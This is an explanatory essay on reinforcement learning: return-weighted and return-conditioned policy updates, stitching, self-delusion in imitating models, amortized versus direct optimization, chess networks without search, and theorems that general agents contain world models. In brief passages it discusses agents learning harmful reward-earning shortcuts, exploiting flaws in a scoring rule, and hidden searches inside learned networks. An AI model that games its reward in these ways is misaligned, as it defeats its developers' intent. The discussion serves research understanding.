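The exact update never lowers the expected return. Russo proved in 2026 that, in a single state, the proportional gain from switching to the new policy's choice equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q to its mean, both taken over the old policy's choices. In the example, Q is 5 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 2, the mean is 3, and the gain is 4/9, which matches the rise from 3 to 4.33. The same identity explains why progress can be very slow. Russo considers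 two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the agent starts by using both equally, one update raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. An agent that compared the two averages, given enough data, would switch to the better option at once.

Štrupl and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge to the best policy if rewards are positive and the policy is an exact table rather than an approximation such as a neural network. "Best" here means best among policies that use only actions the first policy already used, so in the example the updates converge to "always choose A", even if C gives a reward of 20. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives bounds on the number of updates needed to come within ε of the best value. For a single decision, this number grows at most in proportion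 to log(1/ε), although the constant becomes very large when the two best actions are nearly equal in value. For tasks with many steps and discounted rewards, the bound grows as a power of 1/ε, and the power depends on the task.

Exaggerating the differences between rewards can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy the updates converge on. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, transformed the rewards with an exponential function that adapted during learning, which made learning four times as fast in a small test problem. They required the transformation to leave the best policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues showed that Peters and Schaal's conditions do not guarantee this. For example, raising every reward to the fourth power keeps the rewards in the same order, but A now averages 625 and B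 averages 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, so the updates converge on B.

### The action with no record

Exploration is the usual answer to the problem of C. Suppose C yields 20 and the agent starts by choosing it 1% of the time, dividing the rest equally between A and B. C's share rises to 6% after one update, 24% after two, 56% after three and more than 95% after five. If C's share starts at one in a million, C still needs only ten updates to overtake A, but the agent would need about a million trials to see C once. In practice, progress depends on how often the agent tries the action, and the update does nothing to encourage exploration. Russo notes that progress can stall for this reason and suggests deliberately adding exploration when collecting data.

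An action can also end up at zero through bad luck. The formula uses true averages, but a real agent has only its sample, and about 35% of the time, ten trials of B will all yield nothing. Every trial of B then has a weight of zero, and the refitted policy never chooses B again. Losing B does the agent very little harm. But if B yielded 100 when it won, it would average 10, twice as much as A, and the agent would be just as likely to discard it after ten trials.

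Peters and Schaal's robots explored by adding random noise to the motor command that the policy computed from the arm's position and the desired movement. Because the noise came from a bell curve, no command had a probability of exactly zero. The refit became an ordinary regression in which attempts with higher rewards counted for more. It also re-estimated the amount of noise, so exploration could shrink once the successful attempts were close together.

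This kind of policy can also generalise to actions it has never tried. If a motor command of 2 earned a reward of 1 and a command of 4 earned a reward of 3, the weighted average is (2 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 4 = 3.5, a command the robot may never have used. This is a sensible guess if nearby commands have similar effects, but it can be a bad one, because different commands may produce the same hand movement and the average of two good commands isn't always good. Peters and Schaal therefore divided the arm's possible positions and speeds into small regions and fitted a separate linear policy in each, where averaging is safe. After initial random practice movements, a simulated arm with three joints learned nearly optimal commands in about two hours. An arm with seven joints took about six hours and followed its target almost as accurately, though its commands were further from the optimum.

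Generalisation would help with C only if the agent could compare some known feature of C, such as its colour or price, with the same feature of A and B. If C is just a third button, the agent can learn nothing about it from its experience with A and B.

### Asking for a high return

Some methods train on the entire record, including the failures, and let the user choose the level of performance later. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021), which uses the type of neural network behind large language models. The network is trained only to predict each recorded action from the history up to that point and the return the agent went on to collect, so it needs no value estimates. The user then enters a desired return, and the network produces the actions it predicts would accompany that return.

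Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that such a method would learn from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the desired return, β is the policy that produced the data, and P(g | s, a) is how often the return was g after action a in state s. If we ask for a return of 10 in the example, the probability of choosing A is 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0 and the probability of choosing B is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The policy therefore always picks B and averages 1, although A averages 5. Every trial that returned 10 was a trial of B, and the nine in ten trials of B that returned nothing don't affect the result. The aim here was a high average, but B would be the right choice if only a return of 10 were useful.

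*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't help. In its gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. It has correctly learned how often the trajectories that returned 1 involved gambling, but it can't reproduce the luck that made those gambles succeed.

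So from the same twenty trials, return weighting chooses A five times in six, while return conditioning chooses B every time. Russo's analysis explains the difference. We can divide each return by 10 and treat the result as the probability that the trial succeeds, which leaves the goal unchanged. Ten trials of A, each returning 5, then produce five successes on average, and ten trials of B produce one. Imitating the successes gives A a share of 5/6, as return weighting did. If only a return of 10 counts as a success, all the successes come from B.

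However, a demanding definition of success can be useful. Russo considers 100 options. Of these, 99 have an average return of 0.5 and mostly return either very little or close to 1, while the other reliably returns about 0.9. Counting only fairly high returns as successes identifies the reliable option much faster than the faithful conversion does, because most trials of the other options fall short. If the threshold is too high, the volatile options reach it more often than the reliable one, and the new policy is worse than the old one.

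We could fix the problem in the A and B example by asking for 5, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which no request works. Suppose each trial earns a reward of either 1 or 0. A good action earns 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action earns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. Each action then accounts for half of the trials that earned 1, since 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1 both equal 9% of all trials. A policy asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 is worse, since nearly all the trials that earned 0 used the bad action.

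In an environment without randomness, the method can find the best policy if the user asks for the right return and the data contain trajectories that achieved it. Paster and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly tested these methods on Atari games and simulated walking, where repeating a sequence of actions nearly always repeats the result. Their method for random environments, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups and replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. One network assigns the groups, and training penalises it if the group label helps a second network predict the environment's next state. The groups should then reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. In the example, every trial of A would carry the label 5 and every trial of B the label 1, whether or not the trial won.

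Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and CQL, which learns values from recorded data. The best possible average score in each task was 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Averages over past trajectories were enough to solve the problem of luck here, once the method averaged over the failures as well.

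### Joining separate trajectories

Return conditioning has another weakness, unrelated to luck. In one episode on the map of four places, the agent went from the start to a fork, turned left and found nothing. In another, it began at the fork, turned right and found food worth 10. We can add a third episode, in which it took a side path from the start and found a berry worth 1.

The best route, forward and then right, combines parts of separate trajectories, which is called stitching. A policy that weights whole trajectories by their returns will choose the side path, since going forward from the start has always returned 0. A return-conditioned policy asked for a return of 1 also takes the side path. If we ask it for 10 at the start, the formula divides zero by zero, because no trajectory from there returned 10. A neural network will still output an action, but its training does not specify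 which action that should be.

Temporal-difference learning, the rule that replay used on this map, can find the route without a world model. In symbols, with s′ for the next state and a′ for an action there:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + learning rate × (reward + best Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a))

As before, the value of 10 for turning right at the fork spreads back to going forward from the start, which now has a higher value than the berry. The fork appears in two separate episodes, and its stored value carries information from one to the other. The agent now has good values for each action but cannot predict where going forward leads. If the food rots, those values will be out of date, as they were at the first junction.

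In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) explain why collecting more of the same data may not help policies that learn by imitation to reach a given goal, such as a place. If different agents produced the data and each stayed in its own area, some pairs of start and goal never occur in the same trajectory, however many trajectories there are. A policy tested on one of these pairs therefore faces a kind of task that was missing from its training.

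To test this, they built maze datasets in which the recorded agents stayed within separate regions, then asked for routes between regions. They needed new datasets because most of the test pairs in the standard ones, which were meant to test stitching, already occurred together. The Decision Transformer and a simpler imitation method both did poorly on the new data. Neither ten times as much data nor more network layers helped the Decision Transformer much. Altering the training examples improved both methods on most of the mazes. If a trajectory passed close to a point on a second trajectory, training sometimes replaced its goal with a place that the second trajectory reached later. This does some of the stitching in advance, but it requires a way to tell which states are close to each other.

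Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a related problem even in an environment with no randomness. In their task with only four states, the number of trajectories that a return-conditioned policy needs grows exponentially with the horizon. The training data must include a whole trajectory with a high return, and the policy that collected the data almost never takes enough good actions in a row to produce one. Temporal-difference learning only requires the individual steps to appear in the data.

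More recent work has weakened the link between stitching and temporal-difference learning. Trajectories in a realistic task almost never pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant walking on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which rarely does. When trajectories share no state, a value can pass from one to another only if the network treats similar states alike. A network that does this might be able to stitch without temporal-difference learning.

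The experiments used a grid world where an agent carries boxes to target squares. In one task, agents trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and were tested on moving them to the opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference method did almost perfectly, while two methods that learned from complete trajectories did far worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method's success rate also fell to 0%. The agents often moved one box ahead of the others, creating arrangements they had never seen in training.

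In the other task, training always started with one of three boxes already in place and the test started with none, but the agent never had to enter an unfamiliar arrangement during the test. Most of the methods that learned from complete trajectories could also stitch on this task, and larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method.

This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that a larger Decision Transformer did no better, but the experiments differed. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained networks to estimate values, using 500 million steps of experience that their agents collected themselves, while Ghugare and colleagues trained networks to imitate a fixed set of recordings. The newer result shows that generalisation can partly replace temporal-difference learning, at least in a small grid world. It doesn't show that a larger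 Decision Transformer would do better.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A model that predicts an expert's actions can go wrong in another way when it starts to act. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. A model trains on records of these trades, which don't include what the trader knew. The model correctly learns that the trader buys half the time and that a purchase means the price will go up.

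Now the model trades for itself. It buys at random half the time, as the trader seemed to. Once its history includes a purchase, it predicts a profit, because every purchase in its training data led to one. But this purchase wasn't based on any knowledge of the price, which is as likely to fall as to rise. The model uses the probability of a rise given that the trader bought, which is 1, instead of the probability given that the model bought, which is 1/2.

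Douglas and colleagues credit the formal account of this error to Ortega and colleagues, who in 2021 called it an auto-suggestive delusion. Language models may make the same error. A model that can't identify a paper's author may guess "Maxwell". The name then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and in its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was. The model may therefore continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author. Making the model larger or giving it more of the same kind of training text would not remove the error, because its predictions about human writers are already right.

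Retraining the model on its own behaviour can remove this delusion, because the new data show what happens when the model acts without the expert's knowledge. Douglas and colleagues tried this with a simulated padlock that had fifteen switches, ten with the same correct setting in every game and five with a secret setting that changed. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so a small model trained on their games predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the switches. A measure of delusion, which compares the model's predictions about the lock with the truth, fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model was retrained on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. Its success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining had taught it that its attempts often fail, but not the secret settings. A model that learned only from random play found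 the code 0.05% of the time, so the experts' games were still very useful.

The same paper describes a related error, in which a model chooses its current action as if someone less competent would choose the later ones. In a simple card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model asked to play like a winner will start with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always win, because every winner who started that way went on to play two more diamonds.

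Once the model trains on its own games, the record shows diamond openings winning every time, and the proportions begin to shift.

| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Imitates their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After retraining once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After retraining twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After retraining three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

This is the return-weighted update again, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating it leads to an optimal policy if the original policy gives every action some chance in every state. They also tested retraining in noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. When the model moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half a win. They argue this may be one reason language models improve when developers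 train them further on their own answers, though their experiments covered only small games.

A commenter on the forum post *On Goal-Models* observes that fully correcting a Decision Transformer's assumptions about its future self is equivalent to a tree search over trajectories, which can take a lot of computation. Retraining spreads that computation over many rounds of practice, and the agent can then act without searching.

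However, new data cannot correct a badly chosen definition of success. Suppose the agent with actions A and B imitates only the trials that returned 10, then repeats this with new trials. After the first round it always chooses B, and further rounds change nothing because B is the action most likely to return 10. B averages 1 in the new trials, but the agent doesn't learn this because it discards the nine in ten that returned nothing.

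## Can a trained reflex do everything a planner can?

In principle it can. Someone could write a complete table of moves for any planner, like the one for noughts and crosses, listing the planner's action or action probabilities for every history it could face.

The table can be impractically large. An agent that faces a panel of 50 on/off switches would need over a quadrillion rows, one for each arrangement of the switches, and the planner would have to run on every arrangement to fill them in. A trained network has to compress such a table into far fewer numbers after training on a tiny sample of the rows. The practical questions are how large a reflex has to be, how much data it needs, and what is lost by not computing anything new when it acts.

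### Working out an answer or recalling one

Some AI safety researchers describe this contrast with two terms borrowed from statistics. Direct optimization means working out an answer when it is needed, as a planner does.

Amortized optimization learns a function from earlier answers and then evaluates it. It starts from a list of states s₁, s₂, … paired with good actions a₁, a₂, … and fits the parameters φ of a function f:

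φ* = argmin Σ error(f(sᵢ; φ), aᵢ).

In a new state s, the agent outputs f(s; φ*) without searching. Reinforcement learning rarely starts with a list of good actions, so it uses substitutes such as the temporal-difference rule.

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many uses. Suppose a search takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a reflex takes a million units to train and one unit per decision after that. After about 1,000 decisions, the reflex has used less computation in total. Developers of language models face the same choice. They can generate many answers to each question and use a scoring model to pick the best, or they can use the same scores in training so that the first answer is usually good. Many systems, including MuZero, combine the two approaches.

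Researchers who use these terms draw conclusions about how agents behave in situations that their training data did not cover. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time to find strong moves in an unfamiliar position. If its scoring rule has a flaw, more search also makes it more likely to find a move that exploits the flaw. A reflex depends on how its network generalizes, and on this view its behaviour should stay close to what it did in training. Extra computation would mostly make it fit the training data more closely. Developers could then shape the agent through its data as well as its reward, and they would have less reason to expect surprises.

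Critics reply that the learned function could itself contain a search, if searching were the best way to fit the data. Defenders of the distinction doubt that a network with a fixed number of layers has much room for this, but nobody knows how little room a search needs. Critics also point out that developers in reinforcement learning tend to use extra computation to gather more experience, and if the agent finds a harmful shortcut that earns a high reward, the reflex will learn it too. And a reflex can have terrible results just by repeating its old behaviour, as when an agent keeps turning left for food that someone has since poisoned. The reassuring conclusion is most plausible when the reflex imitates a fixed set of recordings that people can inspect, and its surroundings stay much the same.

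### Where the goal is

The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a planner trained by reinforcement learning generally doesn't aim to maximize its reward signal, though people often assume it does. The post considers an agent that learns from experience both a world model and how valuable different situations are. The agent can't apply the true reward function to a future it has only imagined, so it plans with its learned values. The reward signal corrects those values when a prediction turns out wrong.

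In the post's example, a child learns that eating sweets predicts certain reward signals in the brain. Years later, the same person learns that certain neural activity predicts those signals just as well. By then the sweets already account for the reward, so no prediction error remains to shift the desire from the sweets to the neural activity.

At our junction, the planner chooses a path using the entry "food = 10", which it stores separately from its map of the paths. An engineer can point to the part of the program that holds the values, even if the contents are hard to interpret. In model-free learning, according to the post, planning may or may not emerge inside the network, and if it does, its goal may not match the reward. A simple reflex has no separate entry for its goal. "Go left" combines the fact that the food is on the left with the preference for food over water, so changing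 the preference means retraining the reflex. The exception is a reflex that takes a goal as an input and is trained to pursue many different goals.

### Simple worlds with complicated best actions

A planner stores a world model, while a reflex stores a policy. The planner therefore saves space only when the best policy is more complicated than the world. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) constructs a world where the best policy is far more complicated.

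The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Both actions double the number and drop the integer part, which shifts every digit one place to the left and removes the first. Action 1 also adds 2^(−H), where H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, and a small penalty whenever it uses action 1.

When H = 4 and the state is 0.10110, action 0 leads to 0.0110. Action 1 leads to 0.0110 + 0.0001 = 0.0111, which turns the last 0 into a 1. Three moves later, that digit reaches the front and earns a reward. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 if digit H + 1 is a 0.

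The rule can be stated briefly, but a graph of the best action against the state jumps up and down across 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and over two million for H = 20. A graph of what each action does has at most three pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many neurons to represent such a policy. If the agent instead looks k steps ahead and then consults a stored value function, that function needs only about 1/2^k as many pieces.

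To test whether this case was unusual, they generated 1,000 random worlds, with at most four pieces in the graph for each action. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator that favoured more jagged worlds, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces 68.7% of the time. In one of these worlds, a value-learning network with 16,384 hidden neurons was still well short of the best reward after a million trajectories, while planning only three steps ahead with a learned model came close to that reward.

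*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) measures complexity by the size of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. Its opening example amounts to a row of lamps in which each action flips two lamps and the agent earns a reward when all of them are off. The effect of an action is easy to predict. But the agent can reach the reward only if the number of lit lamps is even, and such a circuit needs exponentially many gates to tell even from odd in a long row.

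This result is about values, and the agent can act well without them by repeatedly switching off any two lit lamps. If the number of lit lamps is odd, no policy can succeed.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out a further weakness. The broader family of worlds that Zhu and colleagues studied depends on taking a majority vote among bits, which a small neural network can do even with a fixed number of layers. Feng and Zhong wanted a world whose best policy such a network could not compute, so they built one from 3-SAT, a famous computer science problem.

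Suppose an agent faces a panel of n switches and a list of n rules, each of which mentions three switches, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 7 on". On its first move, the agent may give up and collect 0.5. Otherwise it sets the switches one by one, then earns 1 if every rule holds and 0 if not. A very simple circuit can predict the effect of each move and check the rules at the end. The best first move is to continue if some setting satisfies all the rules and to give up otherwise. Deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete. A proposed setting is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that finds a satisfying one in every case where one exists, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method. If a widely held conjecture is true, no network with a fixed number of layers and a manageable number of neurons can represent the best policy as the panel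 grows.

Feng and Zhong also describe worlds where the policy is easy and only the values are hard. In one, the agent evaluates a logic circuit gate by gate and earns a reward if the final output is 1. It can choose its next gate by a simple rule, but to know the value of its starting position, it would have to know the circuit's final output.

| World | World model | Best policy | Best values |
|---|---|---|---|
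| Binary digits | At most 3 pieces per action | 2^(H+1) pieces | A fractal |
| Lamps | Simple circuit | Switch off two lit lamps | Exponentially large circuit, if it has few layers |
| Switches and rules | Simple circuit | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluating a circuit | Simple circuit | Simple circuit | As hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time |

### What the worst cases leave open

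The panel of switches is hard for a planner too. Even with a perfect model of 50 switches, a planner may have to try a quadrillion settings before its first move, which takes little memory but a very long time. Its advantage over the reflex is that it can spend a second on an easy panel and a week on a hard one, whereas an ordinary network does the same amount of computation for both. A planner that had to answer as quickly as the reflex might do no better.

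NP-completeness also concerns solving every panel correctly. Many panels are easy, and a reflex that fails only on rare, difficult ones would lose very little on average. Dong and colleagues' result does cover approximate policies, but only in the environment they built. They add that in other environments the dynamics can be far more complicated than the values. A robot that only has to stay upright in a room with a television, for example, does not need to predict what the television will show.

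Most evidence from more ordinary tasks comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control jointed bodies. Zhu and colleagues fitted small networks to the dynamics, the rewards and the best values in five of these tasks, and the values had the largest errors in all five. Feng and Zhong ran a similar test on four tasks and included the policy. The values were again the hardest to fit, followed by the policy, then the dynamics and rewards. However, these are errors in predicting a single step, and a planner's errors build up over a rollout.

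Dong and colleagues also looked for a realistic task where a large enough network could not represent the best values, but didn't find one. In the robot tasks they checked, adding a planner to a model-free agent helped it learn from less data, but made no difference once the agent had plenty of experience. This suggests that in such tasks the planner's compact model mostly reduces the data the agent needs, and that a reflex can eventually do as well.

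### Chess without search

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a much bolder case for the reflex in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, summarize his view as being that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations of it. For example, a robot that can see a chair doesn't need to remember where it is. Richens and colleagues say that model-free agents that handle many different tasks have largely borne out his view.

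*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that plays chess at grandmaster level against people without searching, even though the game seems to require looking several moves ahead. The network learned to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search. The training set held 10 million games and 15 billion data points, according to *Stop Regressing* (2024), which used the same set-up. Most positions after the opening are new, so the network couldn't have played this well from memory alone.

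On a test of 10,000 chess puzzles, the largest version, with 270 million parameters, beat the AlphaZero network when AlphaZero's search was switched off, but trailed it when AlphaZero used 400 search simulations. *Stop Regressing* closed that gap by changing how the network learned to predict the value of each move.

Other chess networks have gone further. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network built for playing strength rather than to copy a search engine faithfully. In one position, the network found the only move that saved the game, which set up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break down. A search that stops after a fixed number of moves can easily misjudge a fortress, because the attacker still has more pieces at the end of every line. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a 15-layer network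 from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. The network reaches grandmaster level using only its policy.

Still, these reflexes got much of their skill from planners. The 2024 network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* imitated judgements that Stockfish produced by searching, and Leela's networks learned from games in which they used tree search. The 2024 network remained weaker than Stockfish, and its developers could not tell whether a larger one would catch up. They warn that it always plays the same move in the same position, so a persistent opponent might find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

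*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network of this kind on unfamiliar positions and on variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. The network still chose legal moves, but it played the variants less well than programs that search. So a reflex can learn most of what a planner finds, at least when the rules stay fixed and the planner can label billions of examples, but it replaces the planner less well when the situation changes.

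### A general reflex contains a world model

A chess network has a single goal. Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many goals, and their answer applies to both reflexes and planners.

The agent receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the fork, turning right and arriving at the food, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest any policy could achieve. The world has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can see the full state. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, meaning states where a loss can never be recovered.

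Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The first theorem states that for n greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
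| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

An agent with no failures at depth 11 must therefore contain a rough model of the world, and one with no failures at depth 101 must contain a fairly good one. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 101 must still contain a model that meets the same minimum accuracy as the flawless agent's at depth 11. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the permitted error is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

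The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose turning right at the fork leads to the food with a probability that we don't know, and otherwise to an empty field. The agent can walk back and try again. We give it this goal: turn right at the fork ten times, and either find the food at most r times or find it more than r times. It must commit itself with its first action, by stepping left for "at most r" or right for "more than r". If the true probability is 0.7, the agent faces these odds:

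| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The best choice switches at r = 7, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. We only have to watch the agent's first step for each value of r, without looking inside the agent. Longer series of trials give finer estimates but require the agent to handle deeper goals.

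An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse option meets this condition at r = 6 and r = 7 but not at r = 5 or r = 8. The agent could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

The second theorem concerns myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If going right leads to the food more often than going left, the agent goes right, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic policy reveals nothing about the exact transition probabilities, so a myopic agent does not need a world model.

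Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely on a few, in which case the first theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested this case with agents in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals. Even so, a simplified version of their method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

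### When the agent can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can only partly see. The proof for these agents requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

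Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. We can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes over many trials. If the true probability of success is 0.7, three successes in a row (0.343) are likelier than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are less likely. From those two choices, we can infer that the probability lies between about 0.68 and 0.72.

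The result for partly visible worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent could achieve a goal without knowing it. The best policy for these goals moves almost entirely at random after the first step, which works because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe may not need to know the underlying world at all. This extension therefore gives weaker support to claims about real agents, which usually have limited time and pursue goals they can observe.

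### Containing a model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to a general agent. This is true in the sense that a general agent must have learned how its world works, though it could have learned this through model-free training. Brooks's practical advice therefore partly holds, since a designer need not build a separate world model. But the agent still needs the information that such a model would contain to pursue long-range goals of many kinds.

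The theorem doesn't cover the chess networks. They take no goal as input, and many chess moves are irreversible because pawns can't move backwards.

Even where the theorem applies, Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. A table that held a planner's choice for every combination of history and goal would pass every test in the proof, and we could recover the transition probabilities from it. But the recovery algorithm would be turning those choices into predictions, while the agent only looked up rows. Because the algorithm uses only the policy, it recovers the same model from the table as from the planner, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

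## How can we tell whether an agent is planning?

A lookup table that listed a planner's choice for every situation would behave exactly as the planner does, so in principle behaviour alone cannot prove that an agent plans. But no rat has such a complete table. If an experimenter changes something after training and a rat adjusts before being rewarded or penalised for adjusting, simple habit is an unlikely explanation. Psychologists have used tests based on this idea for almost a century. With neural networks, researchers can also look inside the network for the plan itself.

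### Tests on rats and people

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats run through a maze over many days. *Psych in Real Life*, a set of teaching materials from UCF, describes three groups. One group always found food at the end of the maze, another never did, and the third found none until the eleventh day. By the next day, the third group had caught up with the first.

The rats had evidently learned the maze without any reward, which psychologists call latent learning. Under the simplest temporal-difference rule, every value in the maze would have stayed at 0 for ten days, and the first meal would have raised only the value of the last turn before the food. But the result doesn't show that the rats compared imagined routes at each junction, because an agent that rehearsed the maze between runs, as Dyna does, could have updated all its values overnight and then run by habit.

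Tolman later tried a harder test, in which rats had to work out a route they had never taken. After they had learned an indirect path to food, he blocked it and gave them a fan of new paths. The rats chose the path that led straight towards the food more often than any other. However, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of this experiment and its successors, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking shortcuts.

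The spoiled food at our junction was a version of another test, outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food for free. They then conditioned one group to dislike the food from the lever and a control group to dislike the free food. Experimenters usually do this by making an animal ill after it eats. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

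The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the control group. The lever had to be empty during this test because, if it had still delivered food, the rats could have learned from the unpleasant meals that pressing was no longer worthwhile, as the reactive agent learned from its wasted trips. The control group makes it unlikely that the conditioning had simply put the rats off pressing levers, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

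A rat that passes this test may fail it after more training. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, summarize research showing that, after extensive training under the right conditions, animals keep working for an outcome that has lost its value. Researchers have also found that the two kinds of behaviour depend on different brain regions.

### The two-step task

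Devaluation provides one short test after long training. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that can separate planning from habit on every trial. A player first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers another choice between two options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

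Suppose a player thinks both screens are worth 0.5. She chooses A, lands on blue, which happens only 30% of the time after choosing A, and wins, so she raises her estimate for blue to 0.6. If she plans, she now values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so she should switch to B. A player who relies on habit becomes more likely to repeat A, because she chose A and won.

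| Previous trial | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same choice | Same choice |
| Unusual screen, win | Same choice | Other choice |
| Usual screen, no win | Other choice | Other choice |
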